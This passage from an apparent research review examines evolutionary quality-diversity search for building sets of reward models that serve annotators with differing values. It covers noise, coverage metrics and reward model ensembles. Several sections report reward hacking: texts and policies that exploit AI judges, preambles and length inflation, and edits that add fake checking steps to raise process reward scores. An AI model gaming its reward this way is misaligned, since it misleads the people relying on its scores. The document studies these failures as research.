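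Merging two reward models can't preserve opposite preferences, even when their weights are compatible. Suppose d measures how direct a response is, and two simple reward models score responses as d for group A and −d for group B. An equal merge scores every response 0, so it doesn't distinguish direct answers from cautious ones. A merge that gives A's model 80% of the weight and B's 20% scores responses as 0.6d, which ranks them exactly as A does. Large neural networks don't average this neatly, but a single score still can't rank both the direct and the cautious answer first.

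Merging can also make a specialist more extreme. CycleQD allows negative weights, and combining 1.5 times A's model with −0.5 times B's gives 2d, which has the same ranking as A's model but larger gaps between scores. In a model with many features, such a merge could also change the ranking.

M2N2's method of pairing parents would probably dilute specialists. After choosing one parent, it favours a second that succeeds where the first fails, especially on data points that few other models get right. This is a sensible way to add skills that a maths specialist lacks, but it would pair a majority reward model with the strong B specialist, because the two make opposite choices on every disputed comparison.

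### Groups that want opposite things

CycleQD, M2N2 and Helmuth and colleagues' programs were all tested on tasks with correct answers. One model can in principle be good at both maths and shopping, so losing the specialists is acceptable if a strong generalist replaces them. No such generalist exists when groups want opposite things. If groups A and B disagree on 60% of comparisons, a model's rates of agreement with the two groups can't add up to more than 140%, however long the search runs. Serving both groups well requires a final product that keeps several models and has a way to choose between them.

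The closest evidence comes from an artificial test that Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022) introduced in *A suite of diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*. Each solution is a list of 100 numbers, but only the largest one counts, so a solution can do well on only one of 100 objectives. Shahbandegan and Dolson report that a population of 512 under lexicase selection held optimal solutions for about 40 objectives after 50,000 generations. Non-dominated sorting, which NSGA-II uses to rank solutions into fronts, held them for about 90.

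Non-dominated sorting would suit the example of groups A and B if agreement with each group were a separate objective. The majority model and both specialists would be in the first front, because none of them beats another on both objectives. EvoPref's reported mix of helpful, safe and balanced adapters fits this pattern for its three objectives.

Shahbandegan and Dolson explain the losses under lexicase selection with a formula for the chance that a specialist type survives G generations:

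(1 − (1 − p)ˢ)ᴳ.

Here S is the population size, which is also the number of parents chosen per generation, and p is the chance that each selection picks a given type. A type dies out if it goes one generation without being selected. With 100 equally likely objectives, p is 1/100. For annotators, suppose each case is one contested comparison and a specialist wins only when its own group's comparison comes first. Then p is the group's share of the data. The table applies the formula over 50 generations, the length of the EvoPref run.

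| Group's share of comparisons | Survival with 32 models | Survival with 128 models |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 93% |

The formula assumes that the rest of the population stays the same, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that a population of 32 could keep a specialist for a fifth of annotators but would almost certainly lose one for a twentieth of them.

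In *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) tested unequal shares by adding random duplicates to the 100 objectives. Objectives with more copies come first more often, much as a majority's comparisons would. Without duplicates, a population of 5,000 kept all 100 types of specialist and brought each close to its optimum in all 50 runs. With 400 duplicates, it still kept nearly every type, but fewer of them came close to their optima than in populations of 500 or 1,000.

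The evaluation budget explains part of this result. Every run had the same number of evaluations, so the extra cases cut the largest population from 3,000 generations to 600. A search can therefore retain a minority's specialist model but run too few generations to make it good.

Continuous scores create another difficulty. Exact ties are rare, so the first case usually determines which candidate is selected. Epsilon-lexicase selection therefore keeps every candidate within a margin ε of the best. Shahbandegan and Dolson found that this version performs less well with opposed objectives, although setting ε from the spread of scores helped. They don't establish why, but the two B specialists illustrate one possible reason. With a margin of 10 points, both survive when B comes first. The mild specialist is then selected because it scores 55 on agreement with A, while the other scores 30.

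Developers could protect small groups by first drawing a group at random and then drawing one of its comparisons. With two groups, a comparison from B would come first half the time instead of a fifth of the time. They could also store specialists in an archive for the whole run, since a lexicase population can lose one in a single unlucky generation. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) paired a lexicase population with such an archive, but used the archive only to report statistics. Drawing by group and measuring fitness on B alone both require knowing which annotators belong to B, so neither helps a minority that nobody has identified.

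## Niches filled by noise, style or reward exploits

An elite only has to beat the other candidates in its cell, so a reward model that reflects nobody's values can stay in the archive if the others score lower. A degenerate niche is an occupied cell whose elite represents no real value system. It counts towards cell coverage and usually adds to the QD-score, so neither measure distinguishes it from a valid niche. Noise, style and flaws in the scoring can all produce degenerate niches.

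### Lucky scores

A reward model whose scores are unrelated to an annotator's preferences will agree with that annotator on 50% of comparisons on average. If its accuracy is measured on 50 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. If 40 such models land in one cell, MAP-Elites keeps the one with the highest measured accuracy. The highest of 40 normally distributed values is on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the elite appears to be about 65% accurate. With 256 comparisons, it would appear to be about 57% accurate.

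Forty candidates per cell isn't many. EvoPref's budget of about 1,600 adapters would supply that many to each of 40 cells.

An elite that scored well by luck can also keep a better model out of its niche. If a newcomer's true accuracy in predicting the annotator's choices is 60%, the luckiest of the 40 coin-flippers will outscore it about 70% of the time on 50 comparisons, and about one time in six on 256.

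Usually the candidates differ somewhat in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula to this case. If true quality has standard deviation s and independent measurement errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 3 points and 50 comparisons, the best of 40 models appears to lead by 16.6 points, of which only 2.5 are real. With 256 comparisons, it appears to lead by 9.4 points, of which 4.5 are real.

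Hu and Tang tested Qwen language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. MAP-Elites makes the same kind of selection separately in every cell.

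Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Held-out questions don't necessarily improve the search itself. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than simply keeping the best-scoring version.

Noise can also spread identical models across the grid. Suppose a 10 by 10 grid has axes that measure agreement with two clusters of annotators. Models that choose at random all belong at its centre. But if the search measures agreement with each cluster on 50 comparisons, 1,600 such models would almost certainly occupy at least 16 cells. Some would appear to agree more with the first cluster and others with the second.

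### Re-testing the archive

Researchers who evolve robot controllers know this problem well, because a robot's performance varies from run to run. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a hopping robot that had the best recorded score in a MAP-Elites archive, 2,648. When the researchers ran it again, it hopped a few steps and fell over.

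In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) re-ran every elite 50 times and used the average fitness and descriptors to sort the elites into a new, "corrected" archive. The QD-score loss is the share of the original QD-score that disappears in the corrected archive. Every algorithm they tested had some loss, because some elites were worse than their recorded scores and others had been in the wrong cell.

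In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) re-ran each elite 512 times and compared algorithms on four simulated robots. MAP-Elites had the largest loss. On a two-legged walker, its corrected QD-score was lower than the score of a search that only generated random controllers. MAP-Elites keeps producing slight variations of its elites, which amounts to re-testing similar controllers until one scores well by chance.

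The obvious remedy is to test each candidate several times before admitting it. This did surprisingly badly on the harder tasks, probably because it rejected erratic early controllers that could have led to better ones. Flageat and Cully had more success with methods that admit candidates easily and question them later:

- **Archive-sampling** re-tests the whole archive in every generation and ranks elites by their average results.
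- **Parallel-Adaptive-sampling** does the same but also tests each newcomer about as often as a typical elite.
- **Deep-Grid**, from the same researchers' *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), stores several solutions per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them, even if the newcomer scores lower. Lucky solutions therefore don't last.

Deep-Grid did best on three of the four tasks, and the two re-testing methods did best on the hardest, which used a four-legged robot. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that spends a quarter of each generation's tests on existing elites. It removes them from the archive, adds the new results to their records and lets them compete for re-entry. In the paper's tests, this method at least matched the best earlier method on every task and beat all of them on the four-legged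 robot.

Re-testing a reward model on the same comparisons would repeat any lucky result, because the model normally gives the same response the same score every time. A robot's performance, by contrast, varies between runs. New comparisons are scarce, since the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset made only 67. The search could test on a different random subset each time, but over many generations it would use all of an annotator's comparisons for selection. Some comparisons must therefore stay out of the search entirely.

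### Length, tone and format

A reward model can stay accurate on held-out comparisons while representing only a preference about style. Annotators often disagree about length, for example, so a search can find many such preferences. Descriptors that measure length or tone directly create cells for them.

Sorting reward models by their agreement with annotators can still fill a niche with a model that responds only to style. Suppose some annotators prefer direct answers and others prefer cautious ones, and the direct answer is shorter in 80% of the pairs they disagree on. A reward model that always scores the shorter response higher will agree with the first group on 80% of those pairs, regardless of how direct the responses are. On pairs of equal length, its agreement would fall to about 50%.

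A more revealing test uses short and long versions of both the direct answer and the cautious one. A model that favours directness ranks both direct answers above both cautious ones, while a model that favours brevity ranks both short answers above both long ones. Researchers can vary tone or formatting in the same way.

A developer may still want to serve people who like short answers, but a cell for brevity shouldn't count as a value system.

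Using language models as judges makes this problem worse. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) notes that these judges can give unstable scores and tend to favour longer outputs. If such a judge replaces annotators during the search, models with longer outputs could win in many cells.

### QDAIF's AI-labelled niches

A candidate can also win by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The best evidence on how this affects niches comes from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which evolves texts instead of reward models. It uses language models for every part of MAP-Elites that normally needs a hand-written rule. One model writes a new text after reading examples from the archive. Another judges its quality by answering a yes-or-no question, and the probability of "yes" determines the fitness. The judge also supplies the descriptor, such as whether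 an opinion is positive or negative.

The tasks were to write opinions about plant-based food, sorted by sentiment, and stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre, ending or both. The grid had 20 cells when texts were sorted on one axis and 100 when they were sorted on two. After 2,000 iterations, QDAIF had a higher QD-score than four simpler methods on every task, based on the AI judge's ratings.

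QDAIF also evolved poems in five genres and five tones, with GPT-4 as writer and judge. Its QD-score was 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written independently. But a version that specified the genre and tone of each rewrite did only about as well as requesting new poems with a random genre and tone, so the search adds little when a model can produce a chosen kind of poem on request.

Bradley and colleagues then had six people from the team and its colleagues rate texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, giving 280 annotations. The human QD-score is the sum of the average quality ratings in the categories that the raters recognised, so a method gets no credit for a category that appears only in the AI judge's labels. The table shows averages over three tasks.

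| Method | Human QD-score | Quality rating (1 to 5) | Human–AI agreement on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |

QDAIF had a clear lead when an AI judged the texts, but that lead almost disappeared with human judges. A baseline that used the same fixed examples in every prompt, with no search, did nearly as well, and people liked its texts slightly more.

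The AI's category labels were fairly reliable. Across the whole study, they matched an individual rater's label 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. The AI's agreement with raters rose to 82% on texts where both raters gave the same label, and to 95% where that label wasn't "neutral". But these categories were easy to tell apart, like romance and horror, and raters would probably agree less about which values a response expresses.

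The quality scores were less reliable. Human and AI ratings generally rose together, but not among texts the AI scored between 0.995 and 1. This is especially damaging for MAP-Elites, because selection pushes its elites into the range where the AI score no longer rises with human ratings. Bradley and colleagues suspected that some texts had exploited the AI judge.

Two variations support that suspicion. In one, the search started from texts that the model had written without examples, and the AI's QD-score was about the same but the human QD-score was 0.383 instead of 0.772. In the other, embeddings replaced the judge, and the highest-scoring texts were very similar to the phrase used to describe the topic. The same kind of exploit could occur if a search evolved policies to score well with an AI judge that simulated a group of annotators. The most direct test is to show real people the elites'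 responses, particularly the ones with nearly perfect scores.

### Rewarding diversity only above a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tries to prevent exploits during training. Its method, MoDA, trains a single policy to play six numbered roles, each of which answers the same prompt. The reward for an answer is

q + 100gd − penalties.

Here q is a reward for quality, as scored by a reward model. The gate g is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The diversity term d measures how far the answer's embedding is from that of the most similar of the other five answers. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language, and formatting errors such as mentioning the role number.

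MoDA raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.132 to 0.482 on open-ended prompts held out of training, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. In a simpler test, the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times. The original model named 18 different shades and the trained one named 40.

The next table compares other rewards when the model answers in its numbered roles. MoDA's diversity is lower here than in the main results, perhaps because the researchers trained the comparison models for half as long.

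| Training reward | Benchmark accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No training, roles only | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + diversity | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| MoDA | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The policies with the highest diversity scores were almost useless. Adding quality and diversity together in one objective worked at one weight and failed badly at another. MoDA gave diversity a weight of 100 without failing this way because it did not reward poor answers for being different.

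The gate can only be as good as its reward model, and MoDA's reward model tends to favour long answers. When the researchers trained a different language model, GLM-4-9B, it learned to begin its answers with pointless preambles such as "As a model...". Removing these preambles raised its quality score on one benchmark by 20%. GLM also mixed languages so often that the researchers had to increase the penalty for doing so at least a hundredfold.

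A pooled reward model creates a further problem when answers differ in values. MoDA sets its threshold separately for each prompt, using five answers from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α(highest score − average score).

In the example of the would-be founder, the pooled reward model scores the direct answer 0.85 points above the cautious one. If we set the cautious answer's score to 0 and suppose that four of the five original answers are direct, the average is 0.68, so the threshold is 0.17α. For any positive α, the cautious answer scores below the threshold and gets no diversity reward, although 30% of people prefer it.

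### Incoherent models and unpopular views

Any filter based on pooled agreement can remove a minority's reward model while keeping one that chooses at random. On choices between the direct and cautious answers, a model for the majority agrees with 70% of annotators, a random model with 50%, and a model for the minority with 30%. A filter that removed everything below 40% would delete the minority's model and keep the random one. Pruning outliers from a set of reward functions, discussed in a later section, carries a similar risk.

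A better filter would use the competence measure suggested earlier, accuracy on undisputed comparisons. The cautious model should do well on these, while the coin-flipper would be right only half the time. But a small minority's view may not show up in the votes. If 3% of people hold a view and ten annotators judge each pair, there is a 74% chance that none of the ten holds it. The pair then looks undisputed, and a model that sides with the 3% seems to be making a mistake.

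Unlike noise, an unpopular view predicts what the same person will choose next. Researchers can test for this by setting aside some of each annotator's comparisons before the search begins, ideally every comparison on certain topics. They match annotators to elites using the remaining comparisons, then check how well each elite predicts the choices its annotators made in the comparisons set aside. The elite should also beat the majority's model on contested comparisons, because someone with an unpopular view may agree with the majority about most other things.

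A single annotator provides little evidence. Someone who made 67 contested comparisons could contribute 50 to the search and 17 to the test. A model that guesses at random would get at least 13 of the 17 right about 2.5% of the time, so 13 is a reasonable pass mark. But in an archive of 100 such models, two or three would still pass on average, and a model that predicts 65% of the person's choices would pass only 23% of the time. Pooling the held-out choices of 20 people who share an elite gives 340 comparisons and reduces the standard error to about 2.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 65% from 50%.

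### Shuffling annotators' identities

Held-out accuracy is easier to interpret alongside a control in which no consistent individuals exist. Shuffling annotators' identities provides one:

1. For each pair of responses, randomly reassign the votes among the people who judged it.
2. Repeat the entire procedure on the shuffled data, including any clustering of annotators, the search and the held-out test.
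3. Compare the number of cells that pass with the number from the real data.

Shuffling votes among annotators within each pair preserves the pair's vote share but breaks the link between one person's choices. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer direct answers and 30% always prefer cautious ones. In the real data, someone who chose the cautious answer once will always choose it again. After shuffling, that person's next vote is cautious only about 30% of the time, so the cautious model can no longer predict it. If every annotator instead chooses the direct answer seven times in ten, shuffling makes no difference because there is no consistent minority.

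The clustering must be repeated for each shuffle because a clustering algorithm will usually divide even random data into groups. Running several shuffles gives an estimate of how many cells pass by chance. If an average of five cells pass with shuffled data and six pass with the real data, the archive probably contains little information about people's values.

This control works only if several people judged the same pair, as they did in DICES and part of Community Alignment but not in PRISM.

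A consistent taste for brevity would pass both the held-out test and the shuffled control, so the test with short and long versions is still needed. A real view held by very few people can also fail for lack of data. Asking those annotators more questions would be better than deleting their cell. With another 50 contested comparisons from the annotator in the earlier example, all used for testing, the chance of confirming the 65% model would rise from 23% to about 70%.

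## What archive coverage shows about the people served

Even if an archive passes every test for degenerate niches, some people may still have no model that represents them, because passing shows only that each model represents somebody.

How well an archive serves people with different values depends on annotator coverage, the share of people for whom at least one model predicts their preferences well enough. Cell coverage doesn't measure this because it counts cells, and neither do EvoPref's coverage figures, which count clusters of prompts or regions of text.

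### Full grids and missing people

Suppose an archive fills 99 of its 100 cells, and the empty cell is the only one that suits a fifth of annotators. Cell coverage is 99%, but annotator coverage is at most 80%. Another archive might fill only ten of its 100 cells, but 90% of annotators hold the values those cells represent. Its cell coverage is 10%, and its annotator coverage could be 90%.

Reported coverage can reach 100% even if every search overlooks the same minority, depending on how researchers count cells. Mouret and Clune didn't know how many cells could be filled, so their total included only cells that at least one run of any algorithm had filled.

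Some filled cells perhaps shouldn't count. Wu and Bodhwani argue that measures of Overton pluralism should pair coverage with validity, because a system can seem more pluralistic by producing views that nobody supports. They also want to remove paraphrases so that no position counts twice. In an archive, a degenerate niche is like an unsupported view, and two cells with the same values are like paraphrases of one position.

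### Visited, exploit and repaired coverage

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, by Shihab and Afrin, also analyses what cell coverage can guarantee. The paper searches for flaws in models that score reasoning steps. It defines an exploit as an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and the exploit's severity as the size of that rise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The grid had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five magnitudes. One kind adds plausible "checking" steps around a wrong answer.

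They keep three measures apart:

- **Visited coverage** is the share of cells in which the search tested at least one edit.
- **Exploit coverage** is the share of cells in which it found an exploit.
- **Repaired coverage** is the share of cells in which, after retraining, there is a proven upper limit on the severity of any remaining exploit.

None of these shares measures severity. When step scores were averaged, the model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had exploits in ten of the 25 cells, and the worst raised a score by 0.294. A model from the RLHFlow project had exploits in every cell, but the worst raised a score by only 0.005. Exploit coverage makes the second model look more vulnerable, although its worst exploit was about a fiftieth as severe.

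On a grid this small, with 45 attempts per problem, trying every combination found exploits in 48% of cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites.

### Why a covered fraction can't limit the worst case

Suppose developers repair a share ρ of the cells, so that severity in those cells is at most ε. Let U be the highest severity left anywhere else. The average severity is then at most

ρε + (1 − ρ)U,

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. Repairing more cells therefore improves the guarantee for the average cell.

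Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing a given share of cells does not guarantee a proportional improvement in the worst case, so repairing 96% of cells may not reduce the maximum severity to about 4% of its original value. In their counterexample, every cell starts with the same severity. If developers repair all but one of them perfectly, the worst remaining flaw is as severe as before.

They also ran a simulation on a grid of 576 cells with known severities, a few of them very high. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and an idealised repair cut the severity of each cell it reached to 0.017, on a scale where 1 is the original maximum. The last column of the table shows a proportional rule's predictions.

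| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst severity left | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the worst remaining flaw was more than ten times as severe as the proportional rule predicts. At 99.8% coverage, a single uncovered cell still had a severity of 0.15.

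Limiting the worst case requires knowing how far the untested flaws are from the tested ones. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible flaw to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If every tested flaw has a severity of at most ε, no flaw anywhere can exceed

ε + Lr.

Shihab and Afrin tried this formula on the Qwen model's grid. They set the distance between different kinds of edit to at least 1 and estimated L at 0.46. Testing 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave the same limit, 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, because at least one kind of edit remained untested. The limit fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25 cells. They don't treat even the lower limit as a guarantee, because the true L could be higher than their estimate and 25 cells can't represent every wording.

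### The same argument applied to people

None of these experiments involved annotators, so applying their results to people is an inference. In that inference, each cell stands for a group of people, and severity stands for how badly the archive serves them. An archive that fills 96% of its cells, or even serves 96% of groups, could still fail one group entirely, and the average wouldn't show it.

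The covering-radius formula is easier to apply to people because its Lipschitz constant, L, is known. Suppose a model's match with a person is the share of that person's choices it predicts correctly, and the distance between two people is the share of comparisons on which they choose differently. When two people make the same choice, the model is right about both or wrong about both. Its matches with the two people can therefore differ by at most the distance between them, so L is 1.

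Suppose that for each person the developers checked, the archive has a model that agrees with that person on at least 80% of comparisons. If everyone else differs from someone checked on at most 15% of comparisons, then everyone has a model that agrees with them on at least 65%. But if a group differs from all the checked people on 60% of comparisons, the guaranteed agreement for that group is only 20%, which is too low to be useful.

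The covering radius is much harder to find, because distances can be measured directly only between people who judged the same comparisons, as in the smaller part of DICES. People outside the dataset could be at any distance. Indecision also makes people seem farther apart, since two people with the same mild preference will often choose differently by chance.

One way around this is to assume a form for everyone's preferences. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person wants a weighted sum of fixed rewards, such as 75% helpfulness and 25% harmlessness. A policy trained for one set of weights also works well for similar weights, so policies trained on a fine enough grid of weights cover everyone who fits the assumption. The paper's algorithm, PALM, trains a policy for a grid point only if no earlier policy is good enough there, then removes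 redundant policies. The resulting set provably contains a near-optimal policy for every weighting.

The guarantee may require many policies, because the proven limit on their number grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Its usefulness also depends on having the right rewards. Helpfulness and harmlessness, like EvoPref's fixed objectives, may not separate a religious reply from a secular one, so PALM could cover every weighting of them without serving people who care about the difference.

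### Measuring annotator coverage

Annotator coverage can be calculated from ordinary comparisons if the dataset records who made them. For each person i, developers divide the contested comparisons into a selection set and a test set. They pick the model in the archive that best predicts the selection set, then calculate its match on the test set:

mᵢ = correct predictions in person i's test set / size of that test set.

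Annotator coverage at a threshold τ is the share of the N people whose match reaches it:

C(τ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ ≥ τ],

where 1[mᵢ ≥ τ] is 1 if the match is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The match of the worst-served person is the lowest mᵢ. For the worst-served group, developers average mᵢ within each group and take the lowest average.

Scoring the model on the comparisons used to select it would inflate its score through luck, just as it does within a cell. The best of 100 models that guess at random would correctly predict about 77% of a person's 20 comparisons, so nearly everyone would seem to be covered.

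Small test sets still make measured coverage noisy. If every person's model had a true accuracy of 70%, only 77% of people would count as covered at a 65% threshold when each model is tested on 20 comparisons. Reporting C(τ) at several thresholds would help, as would reporting the same figures for a single model trained on the pooled data. If that model already covers 78% of people, an archive that covers 80% adds little.

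### Finding the worst-served people

Annotator coverage counts people, so failing to serve a group that makes up 3% of annotators lowers coverage by at most three percentage points. Measures that focus on the worst-served would show this failure, but they are more sensitive to noise.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report both average and worst-case accuracy for personalised reward models. Their method represents each person's reward model as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new person. Training gives extra emphasis to people whose choices are hard to predict. On PRISM, they fitted the weights on half of each person's data and tested them on the other half.

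Average accuracy was 64.9% for people whose data wasn't used to train the shared functions. For the worst-served tenth, it was 37.9%, well below chance. This may reflect small samples rather than a model that gets these people's values backwards, since the average person had only about three conversations in the test half, each with perhaps a few comparisons. The table compares the reported figures with a simple calculation that assumes ten test comparisons per person and a true accuracy of 65% for everyone.

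| People | Reported accuracy | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| Worst-served half | 53.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-served fifth | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst-served tenth | 37.9% | 37.4% |

Chance alone could therefore produce the whole pattern, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that each person made ten comparisons. With 20 comparisons each, chance would put the worst-served tenth at about 46%, and the reported figure would suggest real differences between people.

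Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe the general problem. They examined common ways to summarise how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. All of them overstate the differences when the measurements are noisy. For the variance, the error has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

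Developers can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance in accuracy across people. With ten comparisons per person and a true accuracy of 65%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so an observed spread of that size would not be evidence that the archive serves some people worse than others. In a test on US income data, Lum and colleagues found that differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after a correction of this kind.

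The corrected variance shows whether people are served unequally, but it doesn't identify who is served badly. Finding them requires more comparisons from each person or averaging over groups. Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise people whom models already serve poorly. The lowest score is a poor target because it may belong to an annotator who chooses at random, whom no model can predict.

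### How well existing sets of models cover people

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage using people's ratings instead of archive cells. They asked 1,208 Americans about value-laden topics, using 60 questions in all. Participants wrote their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well responses from eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

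The average model covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Together, the eight models from different developers covered 69%, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them represented it. That figure may be slightly too high, because the same ratings were used to pick the best model for each viewpoint and to score it.

Coverage changes when viewpoints are weighted by how many people hold them. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would cover a third of the viewpoints but two-thirds of the people. Across all the questions, the eight models together covered 77% on the weighted measure, so the viewpoints they missed tended to be less common.

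Which models are in the set matters as much as how many there are. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of demographic groups, estimating how closely each model's answer probabilities tracked each group's. Many models' answers had almost no relationship to those of at least one group, and adding one or two models greatly improved coverage of the worst-covered group. A single well-chosen model did fairly well on political ideology, while small random sets often left large gaps. Covering religion, which had more groups, usually took four or five models, compared with two or three for most other traits.

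These models weren't designed to complement one another, but a search could optimise for that directly. *An Efficient Evolutionary Algorithm for Few-for-Many Optimization* (2026) describes the task as finding a small set of solutions so that, for each of many objectives, at least one solution does well. If each objective is how well a model matches one annotator, this is close to maximising annotator coverage, and it needs no descriptor or grid. *Few-for-Many Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies a version in which the scores are noisy, as annotators' choices are.

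Developers could also choose models from a finished archive by first keeping the one that serves the most people, then the one that serves the most of those still unserved, and so on. If they can keep only five models, this could leave small groups without a model that serves them. Judging the set by how well it serves the worst-served group would protect small groups, provided the developers know what the groups are and have enough data on each.

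### Presence and proportion

Even if an archive has a good model for everyone, its coverage doesn't determine how often each view should appear. Suppose an archive has ten cells, each with a good model. One cell represents 90% of people, and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally. If a system answers each question by picking a cell at random, the majority's view appears in only a tenth of the answers.

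That share depends on the grid, not the population. Splitting the majority's cell in two would raise it from 10% to 18% without changing anyone's opinion.

The right rule for choosing a cell depends on the purpose. Sampling all cells equally gives each person an answer from their own cell 10% of the time. Sampling cells in proportion to the number of people in them raises the average to 81%, but someone in one of the small cells gets a matching answer only about 1% of the time. Always using the majority's model raises the average to 90%, but people outside the majority never get a matching answer. If the system knows which cell each user belongs to, it can give everyone a matching answer every time.

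Researchers who summarise public opinion face the same choice. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method that produced five statements about abortion, each meant to represent 20% of the US population. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. To test the statements, the researchers assigned 20 participants to each, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating.

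A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), warns that presenting one statement for a position and one against it can be "highly misleading" if far more people hold one view than the other. Its stricter standard requires each opinion's share of the space to match its share of the population. Under that standard, a view held by 3% of people would not justify one of five equal places, because that would be nearly seven times its share. Overton pluralism would still include the view if it were reasonable.

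## Reward model ensembles and pairwise calibration

Developers already train reward models in sets, though usually not to represent different people. A standard ensemble contains several models trained on the same comparisons and combines their scores into one. A newer kind keeps the models separate and weights them so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Neither kind needs an evolutionary search.

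### Averaging over random seeds

Members of a standard ensemble often differ only in their random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their scores should be similar when the data make clear which response is better and vary when they don't, so variation is a sign that the scores shouldn't be trusted. Developers then train the policy on the average score, or on a more cautious figure such as the minimum, so that a response can't earn a high reward just because one model scores it too highly.

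This variation measures uncertainty about the pooled preference, not disagreement between people. In the example of the would-be founder, 70% of annotators prefer the direct answer, so every member learns a score gap of about 0.85. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one member in 400 will score the cautious answer higher. More data would bring the members closer together, but the annotators would still be split 70/30. The ensemble would look divided only where the vote was nearly even, and chance would then determine which answer each member scored higher. For the same reason, the wider spread of responses from Guo's 28 seeded DPO models doesn't show that they reflect different values.

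Early research on these ensembles was about reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) used synthetic preference labels and argued that ensembles are an effective defence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion.

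"Helping or Herding?" pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

The researchers then used reward models to choose among candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the original policy's. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

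Taking the minimum score across the ensemble generally worked less well than averaging. It also requires a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't supply. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions, but that member would then probably never give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

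Ensembling did not remove some mistakes because the reward models shared them. A policy trained on a helpfulness ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Another policy's summaries doubled in length.

### Shared errors

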